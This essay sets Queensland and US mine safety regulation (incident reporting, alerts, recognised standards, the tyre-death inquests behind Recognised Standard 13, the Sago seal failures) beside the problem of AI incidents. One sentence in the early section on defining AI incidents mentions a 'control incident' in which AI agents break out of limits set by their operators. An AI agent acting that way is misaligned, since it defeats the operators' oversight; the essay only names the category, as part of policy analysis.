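# Turning individual AI incidents into industry-wide required controls: what mining regulation shows

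## The legal steps from a mining accident to a binding duty

Mine safety law sets out how far mining companies must go to protect people from harm, and much of it began with particular accidents. A company that has an accident usually has reason enough to change, but its competitors may never hear what happened, or may decide that their own mines are different. Regulators therefore often want a required control, which is a specific safeguard that every company in an industry must by law either have or match with something at least as good. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem, since a failure in one developer's system could also happen in another's. Mining regulators have been working on this problem for much longer.

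Queensland, a large coal-producing state in north-eastern Australia, separates the steps more clearly than most places do. Cvetkovski and Weston (2025), in *Mining Work Health, Safety Laws and Serious Industrial Crimes in Australia*, found that every other Australian state and territory has broadly brought mining under its general workplace safety law, while Queensland keeps stand-alone mining Acts. Its Act for coal is the *Coal Mining Safety and Health Act 1999* (State of Queensland, version current at 1 July 2026).

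The Act's central requirement is that the risk to people from coal mining be at an "acceptable level". Section 29 defines this as a risk that is within acceptable limits and as low as reasonably achievable, having regard to the likelihood and severity of injury or illness. In September 2025 the Queensland Court of Appeal ruled that the cost of a safety measure is irrelevant to whether a risk is within acceptable limits. The case concerned directives to stop using heavy equipment during severe lightning at the Peak Downs coal mine. Gadens (2025), the law firm that acted for the regulator, described the limit as an absolute measure. A company can commit an offence even if nobody is injured, in which case the maximum fine is 5,000 penalty units. The maximum rises to 30,000 units (about A$5 million at the 2025–26 rate) if the breach causes several deaths.

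For many hazards, though, this general duty lets the mine operator choose the safeguard. The instruments below limit that choice to different degrees.

### What a mine must report, and who investigates

Two definitions in the Act mainly determine which events a mine must report. A serious accident is one that causes a death or puts someone in hospital as an in-patient. A high potential incident is an event, or a series of events, that has or could have had a "significant adverse effect" on someone's safety or health, so it includes near misses.

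AI has no such agreed pair. Used broadly, "AI incident" means an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it, but some definitions leave out near misses, and legal ones usually set a threshold of severity. United States guidance of October 2026 adds a separate "control incident" for AI agents that break out of limits set by their operators. Definitions differ because researchers collecting cases want to catch as much as possible, lawmakers want to spare companies from reporting every wrong answer, and people disagree about which effects of a chatbot or an agent count as harm.

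In a Queensland coal mine, the site senior executive, the most senior officer responsible for the mine, must report accidents and high potential incidents. After a death or serious accident, the executive must report orally, as soon as possible, to both a government inspector and an industry safety and health representative, who works full-time on behalf of coal workers. After a high potential incident, the executive must make this oral report only to the representative. In every case, the executive must then give both of them written notice.

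The mine then carries out its own investigation. Its report must recommend ways to prevent a repeat, and for types of event listed in regulations, it must reach an inspector within 30 days unless the regulator allows longer. Inspectors can investigate any serious accident or high potential incident, and must visit the scene of a fatal one. They can require witnesses to either kind of event to answer questions even if the answers might incriminate them, but prosecutors cannot use an answer against the witness who gave it unless it was false. This protects individuals but not the company, which seems a sensible trade if the aim is to find out quickly what went wrong. For the most serious cases, the minister can set up a board of inquiry, which normally sits in public and whose report goes to parliament.

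Reports of lesser events are useful mostly in large numbers. Resources Safety and Health Queensland (RSHQ), the state's mine safety regulator, based one warning about falling objects on more than 300 incidents. Resources Review's *Queensland's resources regulator warns of increase in drop zone incidents* lists 61 in the second half of 2023, 113 in 2024 and 141 in 2025. Some of that rise could reflect more diligent reporting, but no single mine could have seen the pattern from its own records.

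Under a separate procedure for equipment faults, a manufacturer or supplier that learns of a dangerous defect must tell the chief inspector what it is and name every mine operator or contractor it supplied. The chief inspector can then require a recall, so an accident at one mine can lead to changes at others without a new rule.

### Alerts, guidance notes and directives

RSHQ's quickest way to reach the whole industry is an alert, a notice that describes an incident and recommends precautions. According to RSHQ's *Safety and Health Alerts* page, alerts replaced its earlier "safety notices". RSHQ can issue one well before anyone knows the full cause of an incident. In September 2026, it published an alert about a serious accident involving compressed air at an underground coal mine while the investigation was still under way. It published another in November after problems refilling six sets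 of breathing apparatus during an emergency exercise.

An alert does not itself oblige a mine to do what it recommends. Alerts are probably published under section 275AC of the Act, which allows the minister, RSHQ's chief executive or the chief inspector to publish information about incidents when that is in the public interest, and protects them from defamation claims. If so, section 69 obliges a mine to display any relevant alert where the affected workers are likely to see it. A company that ignored a warning on its own noticeboard would presumably find it harder to convince a court that it had taken reasonable precautions.

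A guidance note is a longer document about managing one hazard, and it is also advisory. Business Queensland's *Recognised standards, guidelines and guidance notes* lists these alongside documents with more legal weight, and coverage of a hazard can be uneven. Heat in underground coal mines is covered by a recognised standard, which mines must follow or match, while heat at surface coal mines is covered only by a guidance note. When a worker went to hospital with suspected dehydration in November 2026, RSHQ responded with an alert to all sites. The hazard is much the same in each case, but a manager who disregards the underground standard is in a worse legal position than one who disregards the surface guidance note.

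If inspectors believe a risk is unacceptable, or may become so, they can issue a directive that takes effect immediately and orders a mine to suspend work or take other action. The maximum penalty for disobeying is 800 penalty units or two years in prison. But a directive binds only the person who receives it, so to cover an industry, inspectors have to send one to each operator. RSHQ has done something close to this for mobile equipment working on stockpiles, according to Mining Weekly's *RSHQ gives directives to Qld miners*, and it also issued a safety bulletin on the hazard.

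### Sections 37 and 38: follow, match or choose

The difference between advice and obligation lies in sections 37 and 38 of the Act, which set three levels of legal force.

If a regulation prescribes a way of achieving an acceptable level of risk, a mine can meet its duty for that risk only by doing what is prescribed. If a regulation prohibits exposure to a risk, the mine must make sure nobody breaks the prohibition. The mine cannot use a different method in either case, even one that seems better.

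A recognised standard, made by the minister, gives a mine more flexibility. The mine may follow a method stated in the standard or adopt another that achieves a level of risk "equal to or better than the acceptable level".

If neither a regulation nor a recognised standard covers a risk, the mine may choose any appropriate way to manage it, but it must still take reasonable precautions and exercise proper diligence.

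Suppose a driver climbs out of a haul truck parked on a slope, and the truck rolls and kills a worker below. Investigators conclude that an interlock, a device that applies the brake whenever the driver leaves the seat, would have prevented the death. Three other mines use the same trucks. Mine A fits interlocks, Mine B cuts trenches across its parking areas to hold the wheels, and Mine C puts up signs reminding drivers to set the brake.

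| | Neither regulation nor standard | Recognised standard states the interlock | Regulation prescribes the interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine A (interlocks) | Complies if it takes proper care over fitting and upkeep | Complies | Complies |
| Mine B (trenches) | Complies if the trenches are a reasonable precaution | Complies if it can prove that the trenches bring the risk to an acceptable level | Breaches its duty, however well the trenches work |
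| Mine C (signs) | Has an arguable case | Almost certainly breaches its duty, since signs rely on the memory that failed in the accident | Breaches its duty |

An alert recommending interlocks would leave all three mines in the first column, and Mine C may or may not improve its practice. A regulation would certainly require Mine C to improve, but until the government amends it, it would also rule out trenches that could turn out to be safer than the device. Under a recognised standard, Mine B can keep its trenches if it shows that they are good enough.

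That work matters because section 48 requires the accused to prove that it followed the standard, or that its alternative achieved an acceptable level of risk. Prosecutors can also put the standard itself in evidence. Recognised standards should therefore not be seen as voluntary codes.

Business Queensland and the Act differ slightly on what an alternative method must match. Business Queensland tells operators that they must be able to show their method is at least equivalent to the method in the standard. The Act uses the acceptable level of risk as the benchmark, which could in principle be less demanding if a standard requires more than is needed to reach that level. The gap is probably narrow in practice, since an acceptable risk must already be as low as reasonably achievable.

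### How Queensland makes a recognised standard

Under sections 71 to 73, the minister may make a recognised standard and must announce it in the government gazette, and RSHQ's chief executive must publish it online. The sections set no test of evidence and require no consultation.

The consultation comes from the regulator's own procedure, which RSHQ sets out in an undated flowchart. The minister first approves work on a standard, either on advice from RSHQ or the industry's advisory committee, or on the minister's own initiative. A coroner or an inquiry may also recommend a standard. RSHQ is supposed to base its advice on data and a risk assessment. An inspector then chairs a group of government, industry and worker representatives who know the subject, and the group writes a draft. Industry, worker organisations and the advisory committee get at least 25 business days to comment on the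 draft, and at least 21 more to comment on the final draft. The minister receives the result, the reasons for accepting or rejecting comments, and a statement of whether the committee agrees. The minister can approve the standard, send it back or reject it.

Under the Act, the advisory committee has ten members: three drawn from nominees of the mine operators, three from nominees of the workers' unions, the chief inspector, two other inspectors, and a chair from RSHQ's board. The Commissioner for Resources Safety & Health's *Coal Mining Safety and Health Advisory Committee* page has a membership list from before September 2025. It shows the Mining and Energy Union and the Electrical Trades Union in the workers' seats, while the Queensland Resources Council, which represents the companies, had filled only one of its three. If the committee splits, it must pass the minority's views to the minister.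 The committee only advises, so neither side can use it to block a standard, but a minister cannot easily claim to have been unaware of an objection.

The two consultation periods add up to a little over nine weeks, but the full process can take far longer. RSHQ's *Public consultation* page describes a draft standard on spontaneous combustion, in which coal heats up and ignites without an outside flame. The first consultation opened in September 2023 and the second closed in May 2024, but the page, last updated in September 2026, still listed the group as considering the comments. RSHQ has also moved faster than its flowchart allows. The first consultation on a revised standard for polymeric chemicals ran from 15 June to 6 July 2026, which is 16 weekdays rather than the flowchart's minimum of 25. The minimum may have changed since the flowchart was drawn, but in any case a minimum that exists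 only in a regulator's procedure is easier to shorten than one in a statute.

The Governor in Council, in effect the state's ministers acting through the governor, makes regulations, while changes to the Act itself need a vote in parliament. For a recent package of changes to both, RSHQ's *Impact Analysis Statement* dates the approval of the underlying analysis to mid-2023. Parliament passed the amending Act about a year later, in June 2024. That Act delayed the start of some new duties, including those on critical controls, the safeguards whose failure would greatly raise the chance of a death.

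### The route in the United States

The American system has alerts and binding rules, but no close equivalent of the recognised standard in between. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor, publishes alerts after deaths and near misses. As in Queensland, these alerts recommend precautions but are not binding.

MSHA ordinarily has to make a rule under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 to create a duty. It publishes a proposal and its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the public has at least 30 days to comment. Anyone who objects can ask for a public hearing. MSHA then considers the comments and issues a final rule, which affected companies or workers can challenge in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Because a court may examine their reasoning, agencies tend to gather a good deal of evidence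 on risks, costs and feasibility before proposing a rule. For grave dangers, MSHA can instead impose an emergency temporary standard, which takes effect before any public comment.

An American mine can replace a required safeguard with another method that gives its miners at least the same protection, but it needs MSHA's approval before it switches. Under Queensland's right to match a standard, a mine can adopt its alternative straight away and defend the choice later if an inspector or prosecutor questions it.

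Congress can bypass MSHA's choices by writing a safeguard into a statute or ordering the agency to make a rule by a fixed date.

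## Tyre deaths in Queensland, 2004 to 2020: repeated alerts, then a recognised standard

After a worker died in February 2004, Queensland's mines inspectorate sent the industry an alert about wheels that burst apart. The state had no recognised standard on the hazard until December 2016. By then, at least three more people had died while changing tyres or wheels at Queensland coal mines. Coroners, who investigate unnatural deaths and can recommend ways to prevent more, held inquests into the first three of these four deaths. They explained fairly clearly why the alerts failed, and the third inquest led directly to the standard.

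### Two rim failures

A tyre under pressure stores a great deal of energy, and the rim has to contain it. On many large mine vehicles the rim is made of several pieces. The tyre slides over a steel base, and a lock ring in a groove at the edge stops the other pieces from sliding off. If the ring leaves its groove, or the base cracks, the escaping air can throw the tyre and pieces of steel outwards with enough force to kill. Workers need to let the air out before they loosen a wheel. If two wheels sit side by side on one hub, workers need to deflate both tyres, because the outer wheel may be all that holds a damaged inner one together.

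Peter Marshall, a senior tyre fitter at the Century zinc mine, almost certainly knew this. The state coroner, Barnes (2006), reconstructed his death in *Inquest into the death of Peter Whitoria Marshall*. On the night of 9 February 2004, the outer tyre of a pair on a haul truck blew out, and its lock ring probably knocked most of the inner wheel's lock ring out of its groove. Marshall began removing the outer wheel while the inner tyre still held about 100 pounds per square inch (psi), roughly three times the pressure in a car tyre. The inner rim came apart and threw the 3.5-ton outer wheel about 13 metres, with Marshall in its path.

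Marshall had helped write the mine's procedures, which required deflation. The mine also had audits, safety meetings and a poster of an exploding rim tearing off a worker's head, and in 2002 it had won an award partly for its safety systems. But two of its four tyre fitters told the investigator that none of them routinely deflated tyres. In August 2005, 18 months after the death, an inspector on an unannounced visit found four workers taking off a front wheel without first deflating the tyre to a safe level. Barnes rejected submissions that he should give no weight to the fitters' statements, which contradicted their earlier ones, and that he should treat the August visit as an isolated incident.

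Barnes distinguished "hard" barriers, such as a wheel that nobody can remove until the tyre has lost its pressure, from "soft" ones, such as training. A hard barrier would have dealt with the problem he had found, because it works whether or not the fitter follows the procedure. Yet two of his three recommendations, made in May 2006, concerned soft barriers. He wanted the mine's owner and main contractor to have a workplace psychologist review the mine's safety culture, and the inspectorate to study how to supervise skilled people who work largely on their own. The third recommendation was that government and industry continue revising Australian Standard 4457, which covers the rims of earthmoving vehicles, with special attention to keeping lock rings in place. Australian Standards have no legal force unless a government adopts them.

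By the time Barnes reported, a second worker had died. Shane Davis, a 29-year-old truck driver at the Foxleigh coal mine, was removing a pair of wheels on 7 August 2005 when the inner rim gave way. According to *Inquest into the death of Shane William Davis* (Hennessy, 2007), the rim had been cracking for weeks or months. Davis's employer, the haulage contractor Korn Mining Services, kept no register of rims at Foxleigh and relied on visual checks to find cracks. When the mine later ordered tests on 46 of Korn's rims, 14 failed. Korn's drivers also did not deflate tyres before removing wheels, although deflating them would have taken five or ten minutes.

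The alert about Marshall's death had probably reached Korn's noticeboard. One of the company's managers knew of the accident but saw no cause for concern, because it involved earthmoving equipment and Korn had none. Most of the drivers came from road haulage, where tyres were not usually deflated before removal. The Australian Standard could be misread in the same way. It covered rims at least 24 inches across, which included Davis's 25-inch rim, but it was written for earthmovers. A consultant's draft of new procedures for Korn, from about May 2005, included partial deflation. Hennessy thought Davis's death might not have happened if that procedure had been in force and the workers had known about it.

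Knowledge alone might not have been enough. A trained tyre fitter who worked at Foxleigh two days a week told the inquest that he left tyres inflated about half the time, mainly because some drivers pressed him to get their trucks moving again.

Regulators publicised Davis's death quickly. Queensland put out a short "newsflash" the next day and a full alert on 22 August. New South Wales followed on 2 September, 26 days after the accident, with an alert titled *Queensland Fatality* (Willoughby, 2005). That alert quoted the essential precaution, which had been in print for eight years. It was a rule in the 1997 edition of Australian Standard 4457 to deflate the tyre to at most 35 kilopascals (about 5 psi) before loosening any wheel nuts.

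At the inquest, several companies gave reasons why the rims had been another company's responsibility. Korn's general manager said he had engaged Beaurepaires, a tyre supplier, to inspect rims and advise on them. Beaurepaires' representative said he had no training in rims and had never suggested otherwise. The two firms had put almost nothing in writing except prices. Rimex, which made the failed rim, could not easily trace who was using its products, and Korn, which had acquired its trucks second-hand, did not know who had made their rims.

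After the hearings, the inspectorate, the union, the mine and other parties met and prepared joint submissions on remedies, which Hennessy called the best possible advice a coroner could receive. Her findings record a proposal for a recognised standard on rubber-tyred vehicles, covering rim safety, inspection and record keeping. She had doubts about it because such a standard could take the initiative away from mine operators, who ought to be able to meet the Act's requirements themselves, and would have to be fairly general to apply widely. She left it out of her recommendations in March 2007, nine years and nine months before the minister approved a standard on much the same subject.

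Hennessy instead asked Standards Australia, which publishes Australian Standards, to reconsider the size limit and to cover multi-piece rims of every size in every industry. She also recommended closer control of contractors, better training for supervisors and a legal duty on suppliers to report dangerous equipment to the regulator as well as to their customers. Queensland's Act now contains that duty.

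### The zipper failure of 2010

Another tyre death occurred at Foxleigh on 18 December 2010. Wayne MacDonald, a 53-year-old driver for a different contractor, LCR Group, had fitted a spare to a coal trailer and crawled between the wheels to lower the jack. As the trailer settled, the spare burst beside him. The blast of air killed him, and apparently no object struck him.

This time the tyre failed, not the rim. Steel cords strengthen the sidewall of a truck tyre. In a "zipper failure", weakened cords break and the sidewall suddenly splits open. Running a tyre underinflated or overloaded flexes and weakens the cords, and a cut or knock can also weaken them. The damage may not be visible. O'Connell (2014), in *Inquest into the death of Wayne MacDonald*, explained that the only warning may be a faint metallic pinging as cords snap during inflation. Somebody had chalked "slow leak" on MacDonald's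 spare, and somebody had later crossed it out and written "OK". Nobody could tell O'Connell how far the tyre had run between the two markings.

Advice to deflate tyres before removing them would not have saved MacDonald, because the spare burst after he had fitted it. His colleague had also followed the correct practice of inflating it in a steel cage. A jack with a longer handle would have kept MacDonald out of the gap between the wheels, and witnesses estimated that modifying one would cost a few hundred dollars.

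The inquest also found confusion about the correct air pressure. Goodyear, which supplied the tyres, had told LCR on a PowerPoint slide that it could load them beyond their normal limit if it kept them at 130 psi or more and drove slowly. Minutes of the meeting recorded a lower figure, and Goodyear did not correct them. Independent experts told O'Connell that the right pressure was about 140 psi, while workers at the mine gave figures between 100 and 125. When inspectors organised a check of 248 tyres the month after the death, workers could reach only 172, and the readings ran from 70 to 130 psi. The trucks had been idle in wet weather, so the readings may overstate the problem, but clearly nobody had been checking most of the inner tyres.

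LCR's lawyers argued that the evidence could not show why this particular tyre had failed, and they largely succeeded on that narrow point. O'Connell also praised LCR for testing wireless pressure sensors. A witness from the mines inspectorate called the accident a one-in-a-billion event, but O'Connell rejected this, pointing to the two earlier inquests. He asked the parties to agree on a list of recommendations, as the parties at the Davis inquest had done. They sent him separate suggestions, but broadly accepted that some kind of standard would help.

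O'Connell made nine recommendations on 9 September 2014. The fifth dealt with standards and, unlike the earlier coroners' recommendations, set a deadline and a fallback. Within two years, there should be an investigation into an Australian Standard for truck tyres up to 24 inches in diameter, followed by the standard itself and, if appropriate, a regulation giving it the force of law. If no Australian Standard existed after two years, the government should introduce a recognised standard under the coal mining Act within one year. O'Connell preferred the national option because a recognised standard would apply only to Queensland's coal mines.

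He complained that the earlier calls for better standards had "fallen upon deaf ears". That was a little harsh. His own recommendation eventually led to the Department of Natural Resources, Mines and Water's *Recognised standard 13 Tyre, wheel and rim management* (2016), whose reference list includes new editions of Australian Standard 4457 from 2007 and 2008. Barnes had therefore got his revision. But both editions still had "earth moving machinery" in their titles, so the gap Hennessy had identified remained.

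### Drafting Recognised Standard 13

The Queensland Government answered only the fifth recommendation, on the grounds that O'Connell had directed the other eight at industry. Its response, *Inquest into the death of Wayne MacDonald* (2015, with later updates), shows that officials started on the fallback without waiting two years. They asked Standards Australia to revive its committee on truck tyres, and also formed a group of government, industry and union members to write a recognised standard.

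The group met on 20 March and 24 April 2015, continued through the year and held its last meeting on 11 February 2016. In March 2016 the department emailed an advanced draft to mining companies, tyre and rim makers, repairers, engineers and the inspectorates of two other states. The industry's advisory committee supported the standard on 28 September, and the minister approved it on 16 December. The government then declared O'Connell's recommendation implemented, though its response does not mention a new Australian Standard.

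| Event | Date | Time until approval on 16 December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Peter Marshall | 10 February 2004 | 12 years 10 months |
| Death of Shane Davis | 7 August 2005 | 11 years 4 months |
| Death of Wayne MacDonald | 18 December 2010 | 6 years, less two days |
| Findings on MacDonald's death | 9 September 2014 | 2 years 3 months |
| First dated meeting of the tripartite group | 20 March 2015 | 1 year 9 months |

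Of the six years after MacDonald's death, about three years and nine months passed before the coroner delivered his findings, which was longer than the drafting took. The law did not require the government to wait for him, but the inquest gave it an independent account of the accident and a public deadline. The government met that deadline almost nine months early, if the fallback year is counted.

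Another death, 32 days before the group's first dated meeting, may have added urgency to its work. On 16 February 2015, a wheel accident in a workshop at the Dawson coal mine killed one worker and injured another. Price, in *Water truck tyre behind Dawson fatality*, reported that the chief inspector of coal mines responded by reissuing the 2011 alert about MacDonald's death, before anyone had established what had happened at Dawson. Alerts were still the regulator's main tool for reaching every mine. Price noted that the death was the Bowen Basin coalfield's third tyre-related death in recent years. Michael Roche, head of the companies' lobby, the Queensland Resources Council, called for a safety review across the coal industry and said he was "sick and tired" of hearing about deaths from tyre explosions.

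### The industry's own study

In March 2015 the board of the Minerals Council of Australia, the national mining lobby, asked for a working group to find out why people were still dying from "a well understood risk". The board was made up of company chief executives. Hassall and Boyle described the group's work in *Addressing Tyre Risks with Critical Control Management*. They wrote that the accident that prompted it killed an experienced tyre fitter and seriously injured a trainee in February 2015, so it was almost certainly the one at Dawson.

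The group pooled records from eight mining companies and a specialist tyre firm. Hassall and Boyle reported 155 serious incidents, including 32 known deaths, but their table gives a different number of deaths. It lists 12 in Australia and 26 under an international heading, so the total is 38 if the international figure excludes Australia and 26 if it includes it. A separate column of serious incidents has a printed total of 32, although its entries add up to 42. Hassall and Boyle may have copied the printed 32 into the text as the number of deaths.

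The pattern in the table is probably more reliable than the totals. Rim failures account for the most deaths both in Australia (4 of 12) and on the international list (12 of 26). Burst tyres account for 19 of the 42 serious incidents but only 3 deaths in Australia and 3 on the international list. The group estimated that people who work with tyres are 10 to 12 times as likely to die on the job as other maintenance fitters in mine workshops.

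On the board's main question, the group concluded that the industry understood the causes of these accidents well and had already identified suitable safeguards, but that mines had significant gaps in understanding, applying and checking those safeguards. Australia also used few "hard controls", meaning physical safeguards of the kind Barnes had described. One example in the paper is a rim shaped so that the tyre cannot be inflated unless the lock ring is correctly in place.

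These conclusions are persuasive partly because they reflect badly on the companies that supplied the experts, and partly because the inquests had found much the same. However, the group of 14 included no frontline tyre workers or supervisors, so it was not well placed to explain why fitters skip a step they know about. It also could not agree on a shared list of critical controls, since each company used different criteria. The group instead produced reference material for each mine to adapt, which no company was required to use.

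### What the standard requires

Recognised Standard 13 applies to all but low-risk tyres, wheels and rims at Queensland coal mines, from purchase to disposal. It applies whether or not a vehicle counts as earthmoving equipment, which closes the loophole that Korn's manager had relied on. Before workers remove a large rim assembly, they must deflate it, and its twin if it has one, to zero or to a safe handling pressure. They should leave enough fasteners in place to stop the wheel moving until a machine is holding it. Mines need inflation cages, equipment for inflating tyres from a distance and marked no-go zones. They also need to track rims individually, test earthmover rims for hidden cracks and train people who work near tyres.

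The standard is weaker on several of the measures O'Connell had wanted after MacDonald's death:

| Subject | O'Connell's recommendation | Recognised Standard 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing tyres before use | Hold every tyre at 120% of its working pressure in a cage for 20 minutes | Optional for truck and bus tyres, and only if the manufacturer agrees |
| Pressure sensors | Let drivers read pressures from the cab, within two years | Encouraged as an extra alert system, with no deadline |
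| Jacks | A handle long enough to keep the worker clear of the tyres | Jacks fit for purpose, with no mention of handle length |
| Special limits set by a supplier | Emboss them permanently on the tyre | Keep them in writing and display them in the tyre bay |

Some of this softening has a plausible technical reason. For the tyres at Foxleigh, 120% of the experts' recommended pressure would have been about 168 psi, but the maximum moulded on the sidewall was 125 psi. A manufacturer might well refuse to endorse the higher pressure. The omission of jack handles is harder to justify, because they were cheap and directly relevant to the death. The drafters treated most hard barriers similarly. For example, they listed safer rim designs among the things a mine should consider when buying equipment, but left the choice to the mine.

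The document also understates its legal force. A note on its first page of guidance states that recognised standards "are not mandatory", although the preface reproduces the Act's follow-or-match rule. A busy manager could easily take the note to mean that the whole document was only advice.

### Donald Rabbitt's death in 2020

Just over three years after the minister approved the standard, Donald Rabbitt died at the Curragh coal mine. He was a 33-year-old tyre fitter for the mining contractor Thiess. On 12 January 2020, he was changing a large wheel on a low loader, a trailer for moving heavy machinery. Colleagues found him trapped under the wheel.

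In its newsflash two days later, *Fatality* (2020), the regulator, Resources Safety & Health Queensland, gave no cause but told mines to review their tyre procedures against Recognised Standard 13 "at a minimum". This was an improvement on 2015, when the chief inspector had only an old alert to send round. Inspectors also issued a directive to the mine. International Coal News reported that production resumed in phases from 17 January and that the mine's owner, Coronado, drew up a separate plan for restarting tyre work.

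In May 2021, 16 months after the death, the Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor (2021) announced charges against both Coronado's operating company and Thiess, and against the mine's former site senior executive. Each company faced a maximum fine of about A$2 million, and the executive faced a fine of about A$200,000 or two years in prison. The prosecutor alleged breaches of general safety duties, such as the duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, and did not mention Recognised Standard 13. This is consistent with the Act, which makes it an offence to breach the duty but not the standard.

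Rabbitt's death shows that a worker can still be killed doing a task covered by a recognised standard. It does not prove that the standard was badly written, since its instructions about holding a wheel securely address at least part of the hazard. Such a death would be expected if, as the working group concluded, the industry knew what to do but applied it unevenly. A standard gives inspectors and courts something definite to compare a mine against, but someone still has to check how tyre work is done, including at night.

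It is also too early to tell from deaths alone whether the standard has helped. Known tyre deaths at Queensland coal mines occurred in 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020, about one every five years. At that rate, the industry would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of going a decade without a death even if the standard had changed nothing. Inspection results, such as how often workers deflate both tyres, would show much sooner whether the standard has helped.

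The standard's scope has been as narrow as O'Connell expected. In November 2018 a tyre fitter died while handling a 2.2-tonne wheel assembly at the Bengalla mine in New South Wales, where the Queensland standard does not apply, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Report into the death of Mr Quinton Moore*. In September 2019 a driver died after going to change a tyre on a trailer at the Port of Brisbane, according to the Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor's *Transport company fined 200000 tyre failure fatality*. He had been due to collect mining equipment, but he was not at a coal mine, so Recognised Standard 13 did not apply. It would not have applied to Peter Marshall either, because he worked at a zinc mine.

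## Sago and Upper Big Branch: emergency rules after two American mine explosions

Queensland's recognised standard on tyres came almost 13 years after Peter Marshall's death. In the United States, MSHA can move much faster by using its emergency power. It did so after explosions at two West Virginia coal mines: Sago, where 12 miners were killed in January 2006, and Upper Big Branch, where 29 were killed in April 2010. The emergency rule on mine seals came more than 16 months after Sago, while the one on rock dust came less than six months after Upper Big Branch. Much of the difference is probably due to how far the research had progressed before each accident.

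### The emergency power

Section 101(b) of the Mine Act directs the Secretary of Labor to issue an emergency temporary standard when miners face "grave danger" from a toxic or harmful substance or another hazard, and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect as soon as it is published in the Federal Register, and inspectors can enforce it in full. It also serves as the proposal for a permanent rule, so comments and hearings come afterwards. The Secretary must issue the permanent rule within nine months.

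The test is easier to meet than it sounds. MSHA's *Sealing of Abandoned Areas* (2007), the emergency standard on seals, relies on a 1977 Senate report to interpret the test. According to that report, MSHA can act before anyone is killed or injured, and without proving the danger with formal evidence. The hazard can also be an old one. The senators wrote that if a danger had gone unremedied, "the need for prompt action is that much more pressing".

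The nine-month deadline puts pressure on the agency, but miners keep their protection if the agency misses it, because under the Act an emergency standard stays in force until a permanent one replaces it.

MSHA has rarely used its power to issue emergency standards. The seals standard was its fourth, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Emergency Standard Requires Much Stronger Underground Coal Mine Seals* (2007). The first two, in 1987 and 2002, dealt with breathing devices and evacuation. The third, MSHA's *Emergency Mine Evacuation* (2006), came about nine weeks after Sago and covered accident notification, safety equipment and evacuation drills. MSHA later planned another for sensors on mining machines, then dropped it in favour of an ordinary rule.

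### The explosion at Sago

When a coal mine operator has finished with an area, it must either keep ventilating the area or close it off with walls called seals. Methane from the coal then collects behind the seals. It can explode when it makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the air and oxygen makes up at least 12%. In a gassy mine, the methane concentration usually rises past that range, leaving too little oxygen for the gas to burn. Until then, the seals may be the only protection from an explosion for people working on the other side. Even later, air leaking in around a seal can create an explosive pocket just behind it.

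Sago's operator had sealed one such area shortly before the accident. *Fatal Underground Coal Mine Explosion*, MSHA's investigation report (Gates, Phillips and colleagues, 2007), concluded that lightning had most likely ignited the methane inside at about 6:26 a.m. on 2 January 2006. No electrical supply reached the area, but the company had left a damaged pump cable about 1,300 feet long in it. Tests suggested that a lightning strike above the mine could induce up to 20,500 volts in the cable, enough to cause a spark.

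The explosion destroyed all ten seals and sent carbon monoxide into the working parts of the mine. One miner died soon afterwards. Twelve others could not get out and barricaded themselves in, but the gas reached them and only one survived.

The seals were made of manufactured blocks that MSHA had accepted as an alternative to concrete. Mining regulations required alternative seals to withstand 20 psi. Workers had not built these seals in the approved way, but MSHA estimated that they could still have withstood 21 psi. The investigators also concluded that the explosion would have destroyed correctly built seals. Better enforcement of the existing rule would therefore not have contained the explosion.

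The investigators estimated that the pressure at the seals exceeded 93 psi. They had no gauge readings from the mine, so they compared the wreckage with that of test seals at the Lake Lynn Experimental Mine, run by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body, and found that the damage at Sago was worse. The 93 psi figure is therefore a somewhat rough minimum.

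The shape of the tunnels helps explain the high pressure. Miners had dug out the floor behind the seals, so the tunnels there were up to 20 feet high, compared with about 6 feet at the seals. As the flame moved into the narrower space, it compressed the gas ahead of it before burning it, an effect engineers call "pressure piling". Gas already compressed to about 45 psi can produce an explosion of as much as 300 psi.

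A second accident followed on 20 May 2006 at the Darby mine in Kentucky, where five miners died. Someone had been using a cutting torch on a metal strap beside a badly built seal. The explosion's pressure exceeded an estimated 22 psi.

### Where 20 psi came from

Congress had required "explosion-proof bulkheads" in 1969 but did not specify how strong they had to be. *Explosion Pressure Design Criteria for New Seals in U.S. Coal Mines* (Zipf, Sapko and Brune, 2007) traced the 20 psi figure to a 1971 report by D. W. Mitchell for the US Bureau of Mines. Mitchell looked at hundreds of test explosions and noticed that the pressure seldom exceeded 20 psi at distances of more than 200 feet from where a small amount of gas had ignited. Most seals were further than that from where people were mining, so 20 psi seemed enough.

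Mitchell assumed that an explosion would start on the working side, and he considered how to keep it out of the sealed area, because engineers generally believed that sealed areas held too much methane to explode. He did not consider an explosion that began behind the seal, as the one at Sago did. MSHA nevertheless wrote his figure into its regulations in 1992.

Other standards were already higher. A 1921 rule for mines on US government land had required 50 psi, based on the judgment of experienced investigators. British engineers also used 50 psi, and German and Polish authorities used about 73 psi.

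MSHA also had an explicit warning. In 1990 an engineer named Stephan, probably the Clete Stephan who later helped investigate Sago, supported the 20 psi figure for explosions in working areas, but pointed out that a newly sealed area passes through the explosive range and that a 20 psi seal might not be strong enough then.

Later accidents supported his view. Zipf and colleagues listed 12 known explosions in sealed areas of American coal mines between 1986 and 2006, and nine of them came before Sago. At least seven of those nine destroyed seals. Three of them occurred at one mine, Oak Grove No. 1, in 1994, 1996 and 1997. Investigators estimated that the third produced a pressure above 20 psi.

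An explosion estimated at about 2 psi blew out two seals at the Mary Lee No. 1 mine in 1993, and one estimated at under 5 psi destroyed five at Oak Grove in 1996. These estimates were not very reliable, but if they were even roughly right, some seals were much weaker than the required 20 psi. Regulators therefore had two reasons to act before 2006. Explosions were starting where the rule assumed they could not, and some seals were failing well below the required strength.

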